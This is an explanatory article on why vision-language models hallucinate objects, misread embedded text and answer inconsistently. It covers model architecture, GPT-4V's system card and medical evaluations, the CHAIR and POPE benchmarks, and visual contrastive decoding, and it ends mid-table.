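# False captions, misread text and inconsistent answers in multimodal models

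## How a vision-language model turns a picture and a question into an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read the total on a scanned invoice, interpret charts and answer questions about medical scans. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models, Google DeepMind's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen-VL all accept images. They are multimodal models, a wider class that also includes systems that handle sound or generate images.

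Three kinds of mistake recur in these models. A hallucination is a fluent statement about an image that the image does not support, such as a caption that mentions a fork when the photo shows a table laid with only a plate and a knife. A misreading is a mistake about embedded text, which is the words, numbers or symbols inside an image. For example, a model may transcribe a hand-painted sign that reads "RESTARAUNT" as "RESTAURANT". An answer is inconsistent if it changes when only the wording of the question changes. For example, a model may answer yes to "Is there a cat under the hedge?" but no to "Does the photo show a cat under the hedge?" Researchers measure inconsistency with a flip rate, the share of questions, or of question pairs, whose answer changes under such a rewording.

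OpenAI tells developers that its models may produce incorrect captions and misinterpret rotated text. Anthropic gives a similar warning in its *Vision* guide about hallucination on low-quality, rotated or very small images. Following one picture through a model helps show where these mistakes could come from.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Suppose the picture is a photograph, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, of a plate, a knife and a folded napkin on a café table, with a small sign on the wall behind. The question is "What is on the table?"

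Software often shrinks the picture before any neural network receives it. Anthropic's standard resolution tier reduces an image of this size to 1,456 by 819 pixels. A letter on the sign that was 20 pixels tall is then less than 8 pixels tall, and later steps cannot recover the lost detail. Anthropic notes that resizing can make text less legible, and its newer models keep 2,576 by 1,449 pixels of the same photograph. With GPT-6 Astra, the developer chooses how much detail to keep. The "low" setting fits the photograph within 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves the letters under 3 pixels tall, while "original" keeps it at full size. A misread sign may therefore result from a default setting, so anyone who tests these models needs to record which setting they used.

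The system then cuts the picture into square patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder also passes information between patches, so that it can represent a grey smear as part of a knife. Many models then merge neighbouring patches to save computation. The result is a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers representing part of the image. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, and reduces these to 256 visual tokens by averaging. Each token then covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a short printed word can share one token with whatever is behind it.

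Using fewer visual tokens per image lowers accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemma Team tested the same models with limits of 1,120 and 280 visual tokens per image. With the lower limit, the 31-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 76.9 to 75.8 on MMMU Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures, but from 92.0 to 82.8 on InfographicVQA, where the answers are in the small print of infographics. The 12-billion-parameter model lost 1.4 points on MMMU Pro and almost 30 on InfographicVQA. A model's reading can therefore get much worse while its general score stays good.

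Information about position can also be lost. The language model receives the visual tokens as a single sequence, so their layout in the picture is kept only if the designers encode it as extra numbers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a scheme that gives every visual token coordinates for height, width and time (the last for video). Models still have trouble with precise location, and OpenAI gives chess positions as an example of what its models struggle with. Resizing an image adds a different error. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of a scanned A4 page that shrinks from 1,075 by 1,520 pixels to 924 by 1,307. A table corner that the model places at (462, 653.5) on the smaller image is at (537.5, 760) on the original. A program that doesn't convert the coordinates will mark the wrong spot even though the model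 located the corner correctly.

Training also affects which details the encoder keeps. Most models start with an encoder that has already learned from a separate task, commonly matching pictures with their captions. One popular encoder, SigLIP 2, learned from 40 billion image–text samples, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). A caption like "lunch at a café" does not list the cutlery, so this training may do little to preserve such details. But the separate training stage may matter less than one would expect. When Brown and colleagues built models from scratch with equal total computation, an encoder trained jointly with the rest of the model did as well on visual questions as encoders trained separately first, though both kinds still learned from captions. Models with no encoder did worse, especially at reading text and charts.

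### From visual tokens to words

The encoder's numbers are not yet in a form that the language model can use. A smaller network, the connector, converts them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

answer = LM( FLAT( CONN( ψ(x) ), φ(σ) ) )

Here x is the image, ψ is the vision encoder, σ is the question, and φ turns the question's words into lists of numbers. CONN is the connector, FLAT joins the visual and text tokens into one sequence, and LM is the language model that continues the sequence. The language model receives the image only through CONN(ψ(x)), so it cannot recover image information that the encoder or connector has lost.

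Li and colleagues tried to measure how much image information is lost in the connector. They found each image's nearest neighbours, the images represented by the most similar numbers, before and after the connector. For two open models, LLaVA and Idefics2, only about half the neighbours stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-VL hardly a tenth did, yet that model was better at finding similar bird photographs after the connector than before it, so a change in neighbours doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost.

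Their other method was to train a network to recover the encoder's output from the connector's output, patch by patch. LLaVA answered "18" when asked "What is the fifth number?" about a photograph. The correct digit was an 8, and the patches that contained it were among the ten that the network recovered worst. This suggests that the connector may have lost detail LLaVA needed, but the link between poor recovery and poor captions was weak across whole test sets (rank correlations between −0.08 and −0.23 for LLaVA and Idefics2) and absent for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers also concede that the fault may lie in their recovery network instead of the connector.

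Once the visual tokens are in place, the language model calculates a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to pick the next word or fragment. It appends its choice to the sequence and repeats the calculation. It writes "A plate and a knife" one word at a time, and each word depends on the image, the question and every word already written.

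A language model has usually been trained on trillions of words before it is trained on any pictures, and has learned which words tend to follow which. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team first adjusted only the connector, using about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-reading data. They then trained all the parts together on some two trillion more tokens, including plain text to preserve the model's language skills. Much of the picture data came from older models. An earlier Qwen model rewrote the captions, and machines labeled 30 million text-reading samples with no human annotation. If the older models tended to add a fork that wasn't in the picture or correct a misspelling they were meant to copy, the new model could learn to make the same errors.

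Brown and colleagues trained their models, as is common, by penalising errors in predicting text, with no target for the visual tokens. This rewards using the picture only when it helps to predict the next word. Where "knife and" already predicts "fork" well, a model can score well on most examples without using the photograph.

Some designs depart from this plan. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which visual tokens never join the text sequence and the language model accesses them through separate layers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and feeds image patches almost directly into the language model, yet it still seems to divide the work in a similar way. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) traces its processing and finds that its early-to-middle layers act as an implicit encoder.

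### When the image and the expected answer disagree

The language prior is what the model would be likely to say based on its training and the text, without the image. An answer is grounded if it depends on what the image shows. An answer can be correct without being grounded. For example, a model that mentions forks whenever it describes a table will usually be right.

A standard rule of probability, Bayes' rule in its odds form, gives a simple way to think about how the two combine:

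posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express the language prior. Odds of 20:1 mean that the model assigns a fork twenty times the probability of no fork. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the evidence from the image fits one answer than the other. The posterior odds determine the answer. All the numbers in the following examples are invented.

| Invented example | Language prior | Evidence from the image | Result | Answer |
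|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table without a fork | 20:1 for "fork" | 4:1 against | 20 ÷ 4 = 5:1 for "fork" | "fork" (wrong) |
| A misspelled sign | 50:1 for the usual spelling | 10:1 for the odd spelling | 50 ÷ 10 = 5:1 for the usual spelling | the usual spelling (wrong) |
| A finding on an X-ray, first wording | 2:1 for "yes" | 1.5:1 against | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33:1 for "yes" | "yes" |
| The same X-ray, second wording | 1:1 | 1.5:1 against | 1.5:1 for "no" | "no" |

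In the fork example, the picture cut the odds in favour of "fork" from 20:1 to 5:1, which was too little to change the word. The model would say "no fork" only if the evidence against a fork were stronger than 20:1. The losses described above (blur, shrinking and merging) matter because they push the likelihood ratio towards 1:1, where the picture has no effect and the answer depends only on the prior. The sign example shows that even fairly clear evidence can be outweighed when the usual spelling is common enough. In the X-ray example, the picture and the evidence stay the same, and the rewording shifts only the prior. A small shift is enough to change the answer because the two sides were nearly level.

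Researchers can calculate the odds between two candidate words from the scores a model gives them. The difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1.6 means odds of about 5:1. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used such scores to compare "blue" with "yellow" through the layers of ten models shown objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They also tested eight wordings of the question on three of the models, with 100 samples each. The outcome was the same under all eight wordings in 81.7% of the samples and varied with the wording in the rest.

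The odds rule is an idealisation. The network runs image and text through the same layers and produces one set of scores, rather than computing a prior and a likelihood ratio separately and multiplying them. Rewording the question may also change what the model extracts from the picture, in which case both terms change and the X-ray example no longer applies. The final odds also don't show whether the visual detail was never registered or was registered but outweighed; finding out takes experiments inside the network. The table also assumes that the software always picks the likelier word. If it instead samples at random according to the probabilities, as chat products often do, odds of 5:1 in favour of the wrong answer produce it five times in six, and the answer can change even when the same question is repeated word for word.

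One of the two terms is easy to isolate roughly with an image-removal test. Researchers ask a question about an image without supplying it, so the answer reflects only the text and the model's training. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several leading models in *Mirage* and often got confident descriptions of pictures that did not exist.

### Two senses of "compounded"

When people call these models' errors compounded, they can mean that a model inherits the weaknesses of each of its parts. Gemma 4's larger models keep their vision encoder frozen during pre-training, so the language part has to work without the details that the encoder misses. It fills them in using learned language patterns, which have their own biases. In the odds rule, a weak encoder lowers the evidence and a strong language pattern raises the prior. Together they can make the model report a fork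 that isn't on the table, an error that either fault alone might not have produced.

One error can also lead to another. This is almost unavoidable when a model generates text word by word, because it treats its own earlier words as part of the text it must continue. If a caption wrongly includes "a knife and a fork", the next sentence is more likely to mention someone sitting down to eat, and if a user asks "Which side is the fork on?", the model will probably name a side. Asadi and colleagues describe a larger-scale case, in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied and bases the rest of the conversation on it. The error can also spread beyond the model when a person or another program takes the false caption as fact and acts on it.

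## GPT-4V in 2023: one set of tests that found all three failures

On September 25, 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, which describes the model's risks and the tests used to assess them. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that takes images as well as text. The card includes examples of the model inventing a detail, misreading text and changing its answer between attempts, but no figures for how often these errors happened. Other researchers measured some of the errors over the next few years, and their results also help to explain what caused them.

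### The testers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began giving outsiders access to it in March 2023. Among them was Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers. The two companies built Be My AI, a tool that describes photos taken on a user's smartphone. An early page about the project, OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, promised "the same level of context and understanding as a human volunteer". Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the tool between March and early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

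More than a thousand early testers also used the model over three months. In a sample of their requests from July and August, a fifth were for a general description or explanation of an image. OpenAI took the sample to learn what people wanted from the model, especially in sensitive areas such as medical advice, not to check whether its answers were right.

OpenAI also recruited outside experts for red teaming, which means looking for ways to make a system fail. Some tested GPT-4V on figures from scientific papers. Others, with medical training, asked it about scans and symptoms as both a layperson and a professional would.

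### The errors they reported

A Be My AI tester said the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that wasn't on the menu. The error could have come from a language prior, since similar restaurants serve similar dishes, or from a smudged line of print. OpenAI gives no further detail.

GPT-4V misread text in scientific diagrams, where it occasionally merged two labels that were close together. In one figure it combined "multipotent hematopoietic stem cell (HSC)" and "self-renewing division" into a term that the figure did not contain. It also missed characters and mathematical symbols, and had trouble with positions and the meanings of colours. The labels may have merged because several pieces of text shared a visual token, but this is a guess, since the card does not describe GPT-4V's vision encoder.

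With medical images, the experts sometimes got a right answer and sometimes a wrong one to the same question. Since the question didn't change, the cause may just have been the random way chat products choose words. Another example is closer to a rewording test, because the content stayed the same and only the presentation changed. Red teamers showed the model pictures of state flags and asked which state to move to, and it favoured whichever flag came first, even when they swapped the order.

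The medical experts also worried that GPT-4V could confuse left and right. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. A model that doesn't apply this convention can put a disease on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was not fit for any medical function.

### What such testing can establish

One confirmed example proves that a model can make an error, but not how often it does. At 25,000 descriptions a day, the menu complaint could come from a model that invents something in every tenth description or from one that does so once a month. To measure the rate, someone has to choose the images by a fixed rule, check every answer and count the correct ones too. The percentages OpenAI gives measure other things, such as how often the model refused to identify a person in a photo.

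Counting the testers' complaints wouldn't give a failure rate either. Red teamers pick images they expect to cause trouble, so their results would overstate the rate in ordinary use. Reports from blind users probably understate it, because someone who can't see the photo has to catch errors some other way. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision people used an object recogniser on packaged food and drink. They noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts.

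The lack of counts also makes progress hard to judge. Be My Eyes found that hallucinations became rarer and less severe during the trial, and testers noticed that text reading improved. These findings may well be right, but nobody outside the two companies can check them from the card.

Knowing that these failures occurred was still enough to justify a warning. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and let them switch from the AI to a human volunteer.

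### Whether the errors come from each modality

The card's introduction states that GPT-4V has the limitations and capabilities of "each modality (text and vision)", along with new capabilities that come from combining them. OpenAI ran no experiment to support this description. If it is complete, each error should come from either poor vision or a weakness that the language model would have without any picture.

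One clinical study gives this idea some support. In October 2023, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, gave the model 150 multiple-choice questions with images from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students. It got 55 wrong. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student then looked for errors in the explanations:

| Error in the explanation | Wrong answers containing it (of 55) |
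|---|---|
| Misunderstanding of the image, such as taking a foot for a hand | 42 (76.3%) |
| Faulty reasoning | 25 (45.5%) |
| Inaccurate text, such as a claim that the drug Saxenda is insulin | 10 (18.2%) |

The last row covers invented medical facts, which are unrelated to reading words in a picture. The counts add up to 77, so at least 12 of the 55 answers contained more than one kind of error. Errors of vision and language therefore did occur together, but we can't tell from the counts whether one caused the other. The 76.3% is a share of GPT-4V's wrong answers, not of all its answers about medical images.

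AMBOSS supplies an expert's hint with each question, usually a short description of the image. With the hints, the model's correct answers rose from 95 to 129 out of 150. (The paper also reports that a hint corrected 22 of the 55 wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 34.) Many errors disappeared once the model had a good written description. But the hints are meant to guide students towards the answer, so they may have done more than make up for poor vision.

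Radiologists in Aachen (Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues, *Revolution or risk?*, 2024) gave GPT-4V 206 images, each with a clear finding, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. It was right 8.3% of the time from the image alone and 29.1% of the time when they added the patient's age, sex and main complaint, a result that the card's sentence leaves out.

This could mean that the complaint helped the model to interpret the image, as it helps a doctor. To test this, the researchers took 47 images that the model had got right only with the added information, and replaced each with a normal image of the same type while keeping the information the same. The model recognised that nothing was wrong in only 4 of the 47 cases. One of the patients was a 66-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness and a fast heartbeat, symptoms that suggest a blood clot in the lung even without a scan. In terms of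 the odds rule, the text had raised the prior so far that the normal image could not offset it. The failure rate is high, even though the test is a little unfair because asking for "the most likely diagnosis" implies that there is something to diagnose.

In five other cases, the added information turned a right answer into a wrong one. Given only an X-ray, GPT-4V correctly identified a dislocated shoulder. When also told that the patient was a 58-year-old man with shoulder pain, it diagnosed rotator cuff impingement, a common cause of such pain. The model gave the text too much weight relative to the image, a problem that can only arise when a model has both. Poor vision can't be the full explanation, because the model had read the same image correctly without the text. Its medical knowledge wasn't at fault either, since impingement is a reasonable guess from the complaint. Five cases are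 few, and random variation may explain some of them, but together with the swapped images they suggest that the card's account is incomplete.

Images sometimes added little to exam scores. On 139 image questions from a Japanese radiology board exam, *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo* reports 45% correct for a model that received the images and 41% for one that received only the text, a difference that could be due to chance. *Performance of GPT-4V in Answering the Japanese Otolaryngology Board Certification Examination Questions* reports that images did help on 46 ear, nose and throat questions, raising accuracy from 30.4% with the text alone to 41.3%.

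### Right diagnoses from misread images

If the text can supply the diagnosis, a correct answer doesn't show that the model read the image correctly. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, checked this with 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They told GPT-4V to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason to an answer. It answered 81.6% of the quizzes correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference materials, a difference too small to be significant.

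Physicians then checked the model's explanations. Among its correct answers, 35.5% had a flawed explanation, most often in the description of the image (27.2%). Errors of reasoning (12.4%) and of medical knowledge (8.9%) were less common. In one case the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause. The 27.2% figure is uncertain because only one physician judged each question. When a second physician rated 34 of them, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

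Researchers at Henry Ford Health in Detroit saw the same thing in questions from a radiology training exam. According to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4V is limited in interpreting radiologic images*, the model got 81.5% of 195 text-only questions right but only 47.8% of 182 questions with images. In a statement from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, one of the researchers, Chad Klochko, described an "alarming tendency" to give correct diagnoses based on incorrect readings of the image.

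GPT-4V's errors were hard to detect from its explanations. In the Aachen study, the findings it described fitted its diagnosis in 92.7% of cases, but only 39% of the findings were visible in the image. The radiologists counted 258 fabricated findings in 412 responses. In one case, the model mistook a CT image of a healthy woman for an X-ray of a foot and diagnosed a bunion. Huppertz and colleagues also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and found no significant relation between the ratings and accuracy.

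The researchers also repeated 20 of the readings. The model scored 19 out of 20 after 30 days and 14 out of 20 after 90. They call this accuracy, but the scores may instead measure agreement with the first readings, because 19 correct answers would be surprising for images picked at random from a set on which the model usually failed. ChatGPT probably also changed during those months, so it is hard to tell whether the differences came from updates or random variation.

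Accuracy for what was nominally one model thus ranged from 8.3% on the Aachen images alone to more than 80% in some multiple-choice tests, depending largely on whether the question came with a patient history and a list of answers. In a later test, Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) report 22 correct answers out of 29, near the top of that range, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*. They also asked the model how much the image had contributed, and it gave an average estimate of 66%, which they warn may be a rationalisation after the fact. Swapping the image, as the Aachen team did, gives much better evidence of how much the image contributes.

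### Blind users' experience since 2023

The Be My Eyes trial produced no error rate, but a later study of blind and low-vision users measured one for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 people for two weeks each between October and December 2024. The participants used an app the researchers had built around GPT-4o, which kept every photo and conversation, 551 entries in all.

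Of the app's opening descriptions, 91.8% contained nothing invented. In an earlier study by the same team, which used an older captioning system and different scoring, only 32% of descriptions got the top mark. The new app also limited each opening description to one sentence, which left less room for invention.

The model did worse on follow-up questions. It correctly answered 311 (56.6%) of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photos, and gave false information in 122 answers (22.2%). On questions about text or graphics, it gave false information in 54 of 156 answers (34.6%). Mistakes in the opening descriptions probably don't account for most of these errors, because the descriptions were so often right.

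Many of the mistakes were small and hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Be My Eyes had warned against similar uses in 2023. One participant asked whether there was blue mould on a piece of cheese. The model said there was none, but a friend nearby could see it.

The model also refused requests inconsistently. It read out the salary details in one participant's letter but refused to read similar personal details for another. It described a person in response to the garbled request "Discord a man there", but might have refused a properly worded request.

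These results can't serve as a before-and-after comparison with Be My AI, because both the app and the model were different. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026, and all the participants were experienced users of such apps. On average, they rated the answers 3.76 out of 5 for trust, and one gradually stopped cross-checking because the model had been right so often.

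## Captions that name objects not in the picture

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted the invented objects in machine-written captions. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which human annotators have labelled 80 kinds of object, such as people, dogs and forks. Depending on the captioning program, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the photo.

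Those programs were far smaller than today's vision-language models and wrote one sentence of about nine words per photo. But researchers still use that study's measure, usually on the same photographs, so its weaknesses affect many of the figures published since.

### Counting invented objects with CHAIR

In 2018 researchers usually graded a caption by comparing it with captions people had written for the same photo. This method can miss an invented object, because a caption with a wrong noun can still score well if enough of its other words match. For a photo of a woman on the phone, one program wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common measure of this type, while another program's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored only 0.54.

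Training a program to get a higher CIDEr score could make it invent more objects. When researchers trained a program called TopDown this way, its CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Rohrbach and colleagues therefore proposed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

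CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

CHAIRi = mentions of invented objects ÷ mentions of all objects

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of the three is invented, so CHAIRi is 1/3, or 33%, and CHAIRs is 1/1, or 100%. If we add the correct caption, which mentions two real objects, CHAIRi for the pair is 1/5 and CHAIRs is 1/2. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

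The software finds objects by matching words in the caption against a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It counts an object as present if either the COCO labels or the human captions include it. Both sources are necessary, because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave things out of their captions. The score covers only the 80 labelled kinds of object, so an invented fork raises it but an invented candle doesn't. Wrong colours and positions don't affect it either.

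### Objects that often occur together

Almost every program falsely named a dining table more often than any other object. The words "sitting" and "top" often came just before the table, as in luggage "sitting on top of a table". Programs also tended to add a laptop to captions for photos of cats, a chair for dogs and a surfboard for beaches.

A program could name a table that isn't in the photo because it misread the image or because "table" usually follows "sitting on top of a". To compare these explanations, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone. In one example, a program wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a photo without a fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The text model predicted "fork", then "spoon", then "bowl",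 which suggests that the error came from the program's language prior, its expectation of which words follow others.

The researchers also compared the full TopDown model with four versions that had parts removed. The versions that invented more objects made errors closer to the text model's predictions. This supports the language-prior explanation but doesn't settle it, because the text model was trained on COCO captions, so its predictions also reflect which objects tend to appear together in COCO photos.

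The same pattern appeared in the first vision-language models. Li, Du and colleagues tested four of them in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) and found that roughly half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in COCO. In photos with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

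*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence because its experiments changed the photos. When the researchers added random noise, models more often invented common objects and objects that usually appear with those in the photo. The odds rule predicts this, since noise weakens the evidence from the image.

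Naming one absent object can also lead a model to name another. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked TopDown from writing the names of absent objects and compared the results with its usual captions. The words after the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time. In some of the usual captions, an invented cat led to an invented chair, or an invented dog to an invented frisbee.

### Yes-or-no questions with POPE

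Li and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on captions. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 COCO photos, with three questions about present objects and three about absent ones for each photo. There are three sets of 3,000 questions, which differ only in how the researchers chose the absent objects:

- **Random:** any objects that are not in the photo.
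- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often occur with those in the photo, such as a fork when there is a knife and a dining table.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original test, answered 88.7% of the random set correctly, 81.4% of the popular set and 74.4% of the adversarial set. It recognised objects that were in the picture about equally well in all three sets, so the drop came from more false "yes" answers about objects that were absent.

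The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. MultiModal-GPT always answered "yes" on the popular and adversarial sets, and LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the questions in the adversarial set.

The main score in the paper, F1, makes such a model look better than it is. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives

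F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%

Li and colleagues also argue that POPE scores depend less on the wording of the prompt than CHAIR scores do. With four wordings of each prompt, LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every POPE question, and a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7% under any wording.

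### Why the two measures disagree

MultiModal-GPT did worst on POPE, yet only 15.0% of its short captions contained an invented object, compared with 32.7% of LLaVA's. A model can leave doubtful objects out of a caption, but POPE's questions cover objects it might never have mentioned, so a tendency to answer "yes" hurts its POPE score much more than its captions. POPE also penalises a model for missing an object that is there, whereas the caption metric CHAIR ignores omissions.

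Length matters too. MultiModal-GPT's captions were less than a fifth as long as LLaVA's. Li and colleagues asked each model for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", two requests with much the same meaning:

| Model | Short caption: average length | CHAIRs | Brief description: average length | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
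| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0% | 45.7 | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

Part of the increase comes simply from mentioning more objects. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one invented object, and a caption with twelve has a 46% chance. CHAIRi would stay at 5% in both cases. But in the experiment, LLaVA's CHAIRi also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, which suggests that the extra objects in long captions are more likely to be invented than the first few.

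In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found the same in captions that LLaVA-1.5, a later version, wrote for 5,000 COCO photos. Invented objects tended to appear later in the captions than real ones, and usually only once.

The cause is less clear, but a common explanation is that the model draws less on the image as the caption gets longer. Researchers estimate this from attention, the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes to the next word. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) reports that about 28% of the object words with the least attention to the image named objects that weren't in it, compared with 9% to 12% of those with more attention.

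Zohrabi and colleagues think such comparisons can mislead. Attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, for real and invented objects alike. When they compared words at the same position, the invented objects usually got as much attention as the real ones, or more. Low attention may therefore just mean that a word came late. The two teams measured attention differently, so this isn't a direct refutation.

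CHAIR scores from different papers are often not comparable because the papers set different limits on caption length. Jana and colleagues cut captions off at 140 tokens (words or word fragments), while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows 512. A model can also lower its CHAIR score just by writing less, so Jana and colleagues also report recall, the share of the objects in the photo that the caption mentions.

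### Wrong and missing labels

Both measures rely on COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked the labels behind POPE by having two people look at all 500 photos again:

| Official POPE answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and missed people in the background. Other questions were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers and removed the ambiguous questions.

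On the original test, a model loses a mark for correctly denying that the scooter is a motorcycle, while a model that answers "yes" too readily gains one. The corrections changed the ranking of 17 open models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by average F1, while InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second. Ovis2-4B moved from third to first. The original scores ranged only from 85.7% to 90.1%, so fairly small corrections could reorder the models.

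Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a model needs to look at a photo more closely. On POPE, 234 of the answers it accepted after a single look were wrong according to the official labels. According to the RePOPE labels, 137 of those answers were right and 41 were about ambiguous questions, which leaves 56 clear errors.

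Label errors also affect CHAIR. If the labels omit a person behind glass, CHAIR counts a correct mention of that person as an invention, unless one of the human captions mentions a person too. If the labels list parsley as broccoli, CHAIR doesn't penalize a caption that makes the same mistake. Missing labels probably affect the scores of long captions most, because long captions are more likely to mention small things in the background. Neuhaus and Hein corrected only the labels for POPE's questions, so they didn't measure the effect on CHAIR.

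### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues' experiments with noise led them to a remedy that needs no extra training. If a model still favours "fork" when noise hides the photo, the preference must come largely from the language prior. Visual contrastive decoding compares the model's scores with and without the noise each time it picks a word:

1. The model scores every possible next word using the original photo.
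2. It scores them again using a noisy copy.
3. The software combines the two scores for each word:

   new score = (1 + α) × score with original − α × score with noisy copy

4. It discards any word whose probability with the original photo is less than β times that of the likeliest word.
5. It converts the remaining scores into probabilities and picks a word.

Leng and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1. The model also gives high scores to grammatical text when it is given the noisy copy, so subtracting those scores could favour nonsense without the fourth step.

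The odds rule shows what the formula does. In the invented example of the table without a fork, the language prior was 20:1 for "fork" and the image reduced this to 5:1. Suppose that the noise removes all the evidence in the image, so the odds with the noisy copy are 20:1. Differences between scores are logarithms of odds, so with α = 1 the new odds are

5² ÷ 20 = 1.25:1 for "fork"

The odds are now nearly even but still favour the wrong word. In general, if the prior odds are P and the likelihood ratio is L, the result is (P × L)² ÷ P = P × L². The prior keeps its full weight, and the evidence from the image counts twice. With α = 2 it counts three times, which gives 3.2:1 against "fork". The extra weight on the image helps if the encoder represented the table correctly, but makes the error worse if it encoded a folded napkin as a fork. Because of the fourth step, the method also can't overturn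 odds of more than 10:1 when β is 0.1.

On POPE, the method raised accuracy for all three models that Leng and colleagues tested. On the adversarial questions about COCO photos, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 79.0% to 80.9%. But accuracy combines two kinds of answer, and the reported precision and recall let us work out each of them:

| Model | Correct "yes" (of 1,500), before → after | False "yes" (of 1,500), before → after |
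|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1,091 → 1,249 | 223 → 323 |
| Qwen-VL | 1,089 → 1,231 | 121 → 203 |
| InstructBLIP | 1,185 → 1,191 | 410 → 304 |

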